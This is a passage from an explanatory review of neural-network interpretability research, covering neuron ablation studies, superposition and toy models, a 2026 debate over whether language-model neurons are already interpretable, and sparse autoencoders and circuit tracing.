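Yin and colleagues therefore devised a score that also accounts for a unit's effect. It multiplies the size of the unit's activation by the size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation would change the model's error. A unit counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its next-highest score. Their units include parts of the attention layers as well as MLP neurons. The table gives the percentage of problems Llama solved in each language before and after units were set to zero.

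| Language | Units removed | Undisturbed | Without the language's units | Without as many random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The result for Go is the most convincing. Removing 315 units almost eliminated the model's ability to write Go but left its success in Python nearly unchanged, at 44.5%. The Python units were much less specific, since removing them also reduced success in JavaScript by 77.6%. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python units barely affected JavaScript, but the evidence that these units matter more than others for Python was weaker. Success in Python fell by 42.9% without them and by 28.6% without the same number of random units.

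The random units weren't matched for activity, so some of the difference may come from the selected units being more active. Activation times gradient also roughly estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero, so the selection again favours units whose removal will do damage. This doesn't explain why the damage was so much greater in Go than in Python, although the requirement that a unit's score be highest in one language partly does. The tests covered only code, so they don't show whether the model could still answer a question in English.

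### Neurons that help or hurt a task

A neuron can also reduce a model's performance. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for helpful and harmful neurons in three models, using multiple-choice questions on four tasks: recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. They used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a lucky guess would count for less.

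They called the 100 highest-scoring neurons for a task good and the 100 lowest-scoring ones bad. To harm performance, they silenced good neurons and doubled bad ones, and to improve it they did the reverse, changing 100 neurons in all, or about 0.03% of those in LLaMA 2-7B. Averaged over the four tasks, the harmful changes lowered accuracy by 51.4% of its original value, and the helpful ones raised it by 16.7%. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect, and neither did changing the 100 most active ones, so activity alone can't explain the result, as in the work on knowledge neurons.

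The effect sizes are probably too favourable, because Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best result for each task. Changing only good neurons still reduced accuracy in LLaMA 2-7B by 42.1%, so the basic finding doesn't depend on choosing the best mixture.

The neurons' function is less clear. On the sentiment task, the intervention lowered accuracy from 56% to about 19%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Losing the ability to judge sentiment would not alone explain a score below chance. The model may also have come to favour certain wrong options, such as "not sure", which was available for every question and never correct.

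Many of the neurons also seem to serve all four tasks. Li and colleagues changed 100 neurons that had been selected for more than one task, which lowered average accuracy by 38.5% in LLaMA 2-7B and by 53.0% in Baichuan 2-7B. Changing each task's own neurons had lowered Baichuan's average accuracy by 54.2%. Since every task required the model to answer with a letter, some of the shared neurons may help it follow that format. The remaining neurons mostly affected their own task.

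Li and colleagues tested only these four tasks, but they found that improving performance on one could harm another. Adjusting LLaMA 2-7B's neurons to improve sentiment judgements raised accuracy by 10.7% on sentiment and lowered it by 11.8% on commonsense reasoning. Adjusting them for commonsense reasoning raised accuracy on that task by 10.7% and lowered it by 18.3% on sentiment. The same neuron can therefore be "good" for one task and "bad" for another.

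### Why an effect doesn't settle the meaning

Interventions can refute an interpretation that seems sound from activations alone, as they did for LAPE's Java neurons. But we can infer little about an effect's cause from its size. A Java program fails if the model omits a semicolon, uses the wrong function name or solves the wrong problem, and each error lowers the success rate in the same way. Yin and colleagues found 12,087 units in Llama that were important in all five languages, and removing them reduced the success rate to zero in each. Researchers who tested only Python might have mistaken these units for Python-specific ones.

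To narrow down the meaning, researchers have to examine which outputs change and on which inputs. Most of these experiments also changed a group of neurons at once, from about four for a fact to thousands for a programming language, so their results don't show what any one neuron does.

If a neuron has one main function, ablating it alone, across varied text, should change the output mainly where that function is relevant. Niu and colleagues came close to this test when they suppressed BERT's singular and plural neurons one at a time and compared the effects on singular, plural and neutral words. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating single H-Neurons as their next step. If ablating a neuron changes nothing, they will also need to check whether one of the many neurons correlated with it has taken over its function.

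## Why one neuron responds to several things

Ablation can show that a neuron affects two unrelated behaviours, but not why they share a neuron. Since 2020, the standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts has been a unit in InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the curve detectors. The unit is called 4e:55, after its layer and its number within that layer. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from Head Topics, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented it as a textbook case because it fired on both cats and cars. Language models have neurons like this too. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

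How researchers should study such neurons depends on why they respond to several things. If a network uses one neuron for unrelated things to save space, no description of the neuron will be both short and accurate, and researchers have to look for meaning in combinations of neurons. If the things are related in a way people have overlooked, a better description may be enough.

### Fitting five features into two dimensions

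For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why this would be useful. With one concept per neuron, 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and in practice far fewer, because recognising dogs also takes neurons for parts of dogs and for unusual-looking dogs. Combinations of activations can represent more concepts than there are neurons. In the essay's example, two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", and other pairs represent the remaining three.

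In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic studied the idea in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values. The network compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column w_i is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed layer. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature back along the direction in which it wrote it. The biases b shift the results up or down. Training minimises

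loss = average of Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Here I_i is the importance of feature i, meaning how heavily an error in it counts toward the loss. The researchers also choose the features' sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the network can give two features a dimension each and ignore the other three. Or it can spread all five directions evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap w_i·w_j between neighbours is cos 72°, or 0.31, and the overlap between non-neighbours is cos 144°, or −0.81. When only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five read-outs before the bias and ReLU are

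1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. The two values of 0.31 are interference, since they wrongly indicate that features 2 and 5 are slightly present. A bias of −0.31 would remove them but also lower the correct read-out to 0.69. The network can make up for this by using longer vectors; with a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

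The arrangement fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their negative overlap cancels both, and the output is 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0, which omits both features and wrongly includes feature 2. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are present, the output is 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0, which is a smaller error.

Whether overlapping is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the others, with the same probability p, and that all five are equally important. A network that ignores three features can do no better for them than to output p every time, which gives an average error of 3p(1 − p). The overlapping network makes no error unless at least two features are present, and for small p the chance of that is roughly 10p². The average errors are:

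| Chance that a feature is present | Two features kept, three ignored | All five overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

Compared with ignoring three of the features, this overlapping arrangement produces twice as much error when features are common, but about 23 times less when each is present 1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues let active features take any value between 0 and 1, and their trained networks also shifted from ignoring features to overlapping them as the features became rarer. Giving a feature its own dimension also makes sense when errors in that feature are heavily penalized. Gurnee and colleagues describe a spectrum, with dedicated dimensions for the most common and important features and increasing overlap for rarer or less important ones. This arrangement needs ReLU, which removes the values of −0.81 from the output.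 A network without ReLU keeps only the most important features.

Individual units of the compressed layer are polysemantic. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first unit activates positively for features 1, 2 and 5 and negatively for features 3 and 4, though the five features are unrelated. This layer has no activation function, so its axes are arbitrary, as the algebra suggests those of the residual stream are. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with ReLU in the compressed layer, and some of its neurons also responded to several features.

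### From the toy model to a language model

The toy model proves that training can produce superposition and explains when its benefits outweigh the interference, but it doesn't establish that language models use it. The researchers supplied the list of features, made them independent in the basic experiments, and scored the network on how well it reproduced every one. A language model has to predict the next token, and nobody knows which features it needs for that or how many there are. Real features are also far from independent. "Dublin" and "Ireland" often occur together, so storing them in overlapping directions would cause much more interference than the toy calculation suggests. A language model can also ignore a fine distinction altogether.

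Gurnee and colleagues asked how far the toy results carry over to full-scale models. The phrase neurons they found in Pythia's early layers are probably the best candidate for superposition in such a model. Phrases fit the toy model's conditions unusually well. A language has far more phrases than a layer has neurons, each phrase is rare, and two unrelated phrases can't end at the same token, so they almost never interfere. Topics and grammatical roles fit less well, since several of them apply to almost every token.

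Even for phrases, though, firing on unrelated things isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Causes that need no superposition

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, a layer has enough dimensions for its features, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose French text gives two gated neurons activations of 0.7 and 0.7, and computer code gives them 0.7 and −0.7. The first neuron responds equally to French and code, but the two features' directions are perpendicular, so each can be read out without interference from the other, however often they occur together.

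A feature can also depend on the size of an activation instead of a direction. A neuron's activation might be about 2 on the names of months and about 8 on years, and later neurons could separate the two by responding only above or below a threshold. The examples that activate the neuron most would all be years, and someone who sampled its weaker activations would conclude that it mixed two things.

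The remaining possibility in the post is a compositional code, in which meaning is represented by a combination of neurons. Three neurons that are each either on or off have eight combinations, enough to identify eight languages. Each neuron would fire for four languages that need not have anything in common, so it would have no clear meaning by itself. Hinton's family tree network used a compositional code that was easier to interpret.

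A neuron could also come to respond to several things by chance. A network's weights start out random, so a neuron may happen to be slightly sensitive to two unrelated things that are both useful for the task. Training can then strengthen both responses, and if the network performs well enough, further training need not separate them. Unlike superposition, which requires a shortage of dimensions, this could happen in a layer with more neurons than it needs.

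Finally, the neuron may respond to one thing that the observer hasn't recognised. Thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on strings in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings, which were web addresses containing "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Comparing the raw passages would not have revealed this link, so a neuron may respond to one thing even when a reader sees no common theme in its top examples.

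### Cammarata's case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to causes other than superposition. The essay attracted so much attention partly because he had helped make superposition the accepted explanation. He calls his view a working hypothesis and begins with the evidence for superposition that had persuaded him and much of the field.

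He now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape. Cats, cars and pool tables activate it, and Head Topics reports that the nose of a bullet train does too, while round shapes inhibit it. He says he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also mentions V-shaped flames. The flames are the most telling example because a neuron that simply stored cats and cars in the same place would not be expected to respond to them.

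On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. If the neuron fires more strongly on a cat's face than on a flame with an equally sharp V, then "V shape" is only part of the description. Researchers could settle this with drawings, as they did for the curve detectors, by varying the angle of the V for the same object and then varying the object at the same angle.

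The essay also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This undermines the example because overlapping directions are useful in the toy model only if the second half of the network separates the features again. A feature that is never separated hasn't been stored in superposition.

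Cammarata's main experimental evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret. He changed the architecture using techniques other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer had become easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, the retrained network should still have had them, because it had the same number of neurons and learned from the same images. He concludes that the old architecture had caused the problem and that weak tools had made it look worse.

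Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should instead respond to more unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, though Cammarata used his own standard for "easily interpretable". It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the toy network also ignores fine distinctions when its features are too common or unimportant to be worth the interference. An image classifier that has to tell apart a fixed list of categories may also need fewer features than a language model, which has to deal with every name, phrase and fact in its training text.

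### How neurons grow offshoots

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. In his example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then also to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last step is reasonable because "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing and lead to similar continuations. Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" in the trained model would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

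The idea dates from a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched neurons develop during training. He says he has since done so and has found the same pattern everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the hardest neurons to interpret that he could find, he saw that they had expanded to respond to related things instead of combining things at random.

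This leads him to doubt that nouns are the right way to describe neurons. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him saying he now thinks of neurons as "control flow", a programmer's term for the rules that determine which part of a program runs next. On this view, a neuron often opens or closes off a region of the network, and researchers should ask what it lets through. Some of the neurons he reports would be hard to name with a noun, such as one, quoted by Thezvi, that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

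If a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, the particular combination in a neuron is uninformative, and researchers have to train another model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. If neurons instead combine features because they are related, the combination shows what the network treats as similar, and researchers can study the neurons directly.

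### The audits of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B

The claim that most language neurons are readable is based on two audits. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern AI tools to audit GPT-2 XL. He sampled 500 neurons, enough to keep sampling error small. If about 70% of them have one main meaning, the share for the whole model, judged by the same standard, is very likely between 66% and 74%.

The other is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

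These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project could interpret, as thezvi points out, although news reports have made the comparison, which suggests a fiftyfold improvement. The 1.7% reflects how well a simulator could predict activations from GPT-4's descriptions, while the newer figures are judgements about whether a neuron's activations belong together. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the *Titanic*, 3 on steam engines and 2 on stories of other voyages. An auditor can reasonably judge that it has one main function. To do well on the 2023 test, the description would have to mention the weaker responses, and the simulator would have to predict how weak they are.

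The Qwen figure also comes from a much newer model and counts poles rather than neurons. If 90% of poles had one main function, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main function in only 81% of neurons. The GPT-2 XL audit is the better comparison with 2023 because the model is the same and counting poles makes almost no difference there. It suggests that 1.7% was far too low as an estimate of how many neurons have a describable meaning, though it can't show by how much. To measure the improvement, someone would have to score the new descriptions with the 2023 method or judge the 2023 descriptions by the new standard.

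Neither percentage shows that neurons are special, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT can look just as meaningful as its neurons. To learn how much of the 70% reflects the neurons and how much reflects people's tendency to find themes, people would have to judge both neurons and random directions from the same layers without knowing which are which.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on the layer, what counts as one thing, and the threshold for weak activations. The same idiom in two languages, for instance, could count as one thing or two, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Counting only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons in the samples he examined more closely weren't arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples are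 small. He included a single percentage mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

His tools also made errors that lowered the figures. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fires just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text. This point is fair, and it agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a neuron's effect on the next token can be clearer than its top examples. His opposition to standardising thresholds across neurons is harder to accept. He thinks researchers should respect each neuron's natural range, but researchers who set a separate threshold for each neuron can usually find one that leaves a single theme.

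### The critics and the companion paper

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The objection is hard to answer because almost any two things can be connected in a few small steps. *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with a hypothetical neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to show how a hidden theme can explain what a neuron responds to, but it shows equally well how easily someone could invent such a theme. "Made in Italy" is a finding only if the neuron also fires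 on Italian shoes and does not fire on German sports cars.

Recursive generalization makes the problem worse, because it allows a neuron to respond to things with no common theme, provided that a chain connects them. Suppose a company uses the "diy" neuron to detect when customers ask about home repairs. It will get false alarms from other words containing "iy", whether superposition or generalization brought the two together. For this purpose, the neuron has two meanings. Cammarata can rightly reply that how the neuron acquired these meanings matters a great deal to someone studying how networks learn, and that researchers can trace a chain but not an arbitrary mixture. His 90% is relevant to the cause of polysemanticity, but it isn't a count of monosemantic neurons in the usual sense.

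Stricter tests of neuron descriptions would resolve part of the dispute. The obvious candidate is Huang and colleagues' test, which counts both the times a neuron fails to fire when its description says it should and the times it fires when the description doesn't apply. Any claim such as "this neuron has one main job" should include both counts.

A technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Its five researchers, who include Cammarata, conclude that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". They go beyond the essay by comparing neurons with random directions and by testing descriptions in several ways, including whether they predict activations and whether someone can use them to write text that makes the neuron fire. They also identify the small circuits in which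 a neuron takes part, group similar circuits into "modes", and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one or several, which is more detailed than a choice between one meaning and many. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. Researchers can measure how often that neuron is in each mode, but whether it has one meaning depends on how they define the term.

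"Sparse" in that conclusion refers to how many neurons a model needs at each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a test that keeps only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer, sets the others to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 7.8%), while leaving one always-active expert intact, raised the loss by 2.9%.

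Inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous critic, objects that these sparsity figures come from a single model. The critic measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, and it also fell with size in the three other model families that don't use mixture-of-experts. But the number of neurons needed rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell. The largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

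This is compatible with the claim that each neuron has one job, since a model could use very many single-purpose neurons at once, but it makes that claim less useful. Explaining one prediction would require covering more neurons in a larger model, and a reader can't follow thousands of them, however clearly each is labelled. This also counts against Cammarata's hope, which he calls highly speculative, that understanding neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

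Head Topics credits Nanda with a related argument, that a full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits. A list of neurons does not explain what the model does. Nanda's worry about completeness, which he illustrated with a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks, applies even to a very good list. In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, the 2–4% that Cammarata and his colleagues don't understand would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Nobody has reason to assume that the poles that matter for safety are among those they do understand, and a pole may be poorly understood because it does something unusual.

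### Predictions that separate the two theories

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to fire on things that look unrelated, so another list of such neurons won't decide between them. They do differ in what else they lead one to expect:

| Observation | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Things that rarely occur together | Things linked by small steps |
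| Inputs that lie between the two things | Little or no response | Some response |
| Development during training | Responses can appear without a link to earlier ones | Each new response extends an earlier one |
| Retraining from new random weights | Mostly different combinations | Often similar combinations |
| A much smaller network | More unrelated things per neuron | Broader concepts |
| Later layers | Recover each feature from several neurons | Can often use one neuron's output directly |

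The response of 4e:55 to V-shaped flames favours generalization. The phrase neurons in Pythia's early layers look more like superposition, because they fire on phrases with no known link and identifying a phrase takes several of them. One theory need not explain every neuron, since a network could use superposition for thousands of rare phrases and generalization for broad topics. Cammarata says only that superposition is rare enough not to hinder the study of neurons.

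Retraining would be an especially good test for language models because it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is related. Researchers could train the same model several times, find the neurons that fire on "diy" in each, and check how often they also fire on "iy". The combinations should change between runs whether they come from accidents of training or from superposition, so a change wouldn't show which was the cause. But neither would easily explain a combination that kept recurring. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of five GPT-2 models is a start, but it matched neurons by the overall similarity of their activations, so it can't show whether the same unusual pairings recur.

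A neuron's output offers another test, because an ordinary MLP neuron adds a multiple of the same vector every time it fires. In the toy network, the first unit raises the read-outs of features 1, 2 and 5 together whenever it is positive, and later processing has to cancel the unwanted part. If language models work this way, a neuron that fires on one concept should regularly add information about an unrelated one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They interpreted what each neuron added to the residual stream and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

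One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, makes "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. These inputs are as unrelated as cats and cars, and the neuron's machine-written description doesn't mention the name, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. Neither similarity of topic nor a shortage of space would have suggested this connection. The example supports Cammarata's advice to ask what a neuron does to the rest of the network.

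The 1% is a share of cases, not neurons, and it depends on how well the method detects faint contributions, which is how interference would appear. It is still the most direct evidence so far against widespread superposition in MLP neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without the neurons being arbitrary mixtures.

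## Neurons compared with other units of analysis

If changing a model's answer about one fact means changing many neurons, a single neuron may be too small a unit to explain that answer, even if the neuron's meaning is clear. Researchers have therefore looked for other units. The most widely used are those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that represents a model's activations with a few active units from a large set.

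### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations from one place in a model, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream, and tries to rebuild them. Its first part, the encoder, calculates how active each unit is:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + c_i)

Here x is the list of the model's activations at one token, and e_i and c_i are the weights and bias of unit i. The second part, the decoder, gives each unit a direction d_i and adds the directions up in proportion to the units' activity:

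x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training minimises the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many units at once, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink f_i and lengthen d_i to compensate, reducing the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A variant called Top-K has no penalty and keeps only the k most active units. Researchers usually call SAE units features, although the model itself may not use them.

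Suppose two neurons have activations of (5, 0) on French text, (0, 5) on computer code and (3, 4) on recipes. Each neuron responds to two unrelated things. An SAE could separate all three with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a decoder bias of zero and this encoder:

French: f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾x₂)

code: f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1⅓x₁)

recipes: f₃ = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5)

On French text, only the first unit is active, with a value of 5. On recipes, the first two units are zero and the third is 17.5 − 12.5 = 5, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild (3, 4) just as accurately by setting the French unit to 3 and the code unit to 4, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ, so training favours the recipe unit.

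The preference for little activity is an assumption that can be wrong. Code with French comments might produce the sum of the first two patterns, (5, 5). The correct description, 5 of French and 5 of code, has a penalty of 10λ. But 1.25 of French and 6.25 of recipes gives the same vector with a penalty of only 7.5λ, so the penalty favours a description that includes recipes even though the text contains none.

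### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 units, and the paper focused on one with 4,096.

One feature found by Bricken and colleagues fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of the tokens on which its activation is above 5. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No neuron responds to Arabic in the same way. The top 20 examples for all the neurons combined included just one Arabic passage, and the neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

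To check whether this was typical, one researcher scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, reading examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. A score above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. In another test, Claude used descriptions of the units to predict which tokens they promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

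The difference is large, but one rater, who was also a co-author, gave all the scores, and the model was very small. With only 512 neurons, few could specialize in a single subject. There were also eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature could cover a narrower subject. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of both.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method also works on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token. However, about 65% of the units in the largest SAE never fired on 10 million tokens.

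The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues held its activation at ten times the maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on errors in computer code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model report an error in code that had none.

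Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features matched single neurons. For 82% of the features they tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Claude 3 Opus described randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons. The low correlations show that the SAE found something other than single neurons, but neurons may still be meaningful, since a feature in the residual stream may combine the outputs of many neurons that each do something narrower.

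### Linking features into circuits

A list of features shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computes one representation from another. To study this, researchers use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active units. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used cross-layer transcoders, whose units can contribute to the output of several layers.

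For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed, so that they can calculate one unit's influence on another by multiplication. If a "Dallas" unit has an activation of 2, and each point of activation adds 0.6 to the input of a "Texas" unit, the link between them has a strength of 1.2. Keeping only the strong links leaves a readable graph, called an attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method, known as circuit tracing, to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku's path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

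The graph describes a substitute for the model, in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. Transcoders don't reproduce those layers exactly, so the graph also needs error terms for the difference, and these have no interpretation. If an important link passes through an error term, the explanation stops there. Arora and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's paper on the method leaves out an obvious comparison with the same tracing procedure applied to the model's own neurons. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the paper how much the transcoders helped.

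### Whether SAE features belong to the model

The features an SAE finds change with its size, which is evidence that they aren't the model's own units. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 512 units had a single feature for Base64, while the one with 4,096 units had three, one each for letters, digits and strings that contain encoded text.

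Defenders of SAEs call this feature splitting and have a reasonable explanation for it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has some ideal set of fine-grained features and that a small SAE summarizes them. On this view, "San Francisco" is a coarse but true description. The researchers also learned from the three Base64 features that the model distinguishes between kinds of Base64, which they hadn't expected.

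In larger SAEs, some features split, others merge, and new ones appear, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE. Whether a concept gets a feature also depends on how often it occurs in text. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one in N, where N is the number of units that ever fire. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working units to have an even chance. Which concepts get features therefore depends partly on the researcher's budget.

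A larger SAE doesn't always help either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove limits on which concepts SAE units can isolate. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a concept's examples lie at (0, 0), and other text lies at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the centre from all four neighbours, so no single unit can isolate the concept. Four units can isolate it together if each excludes a different neighbour, because only the centre then activates all four. But if the concept is instead the four outer points, any unit that fires on all of them also fires on the centre. Requiring several units to be active together therefore can't isolate the concept, however many units the SAE has.

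In the first of these cases, SAE units, like neurons, may need to be read in groups. With ten units, there are already 55 combinations of one or two units.

Bricken and colleagues' main evidence that features are more than a product of the SAE comes from a second transformer, which they trained on the same text from different random weights. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. High correlations were easier to find for features because they had more candidates to match with. But features that fired on the same tokens also tended to help predict the same next tokens. This is stronger evidence because the SAEs were trained only on activations, without any information about effects on the output.

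### Features in models that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising the weights of image classifiers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, it read text with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature fired on those tokens.

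In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But the scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the overlap wasn't because the test gives everything a high score.

One likely reason is that text has structure before a model processes it. A particular word always enters a random network as the same vector, and the network can carry that regularity forward. An SAE unit that fires on the word then has a short, accurate description, but it reflects the structure of the text, since the model has learned nothing.

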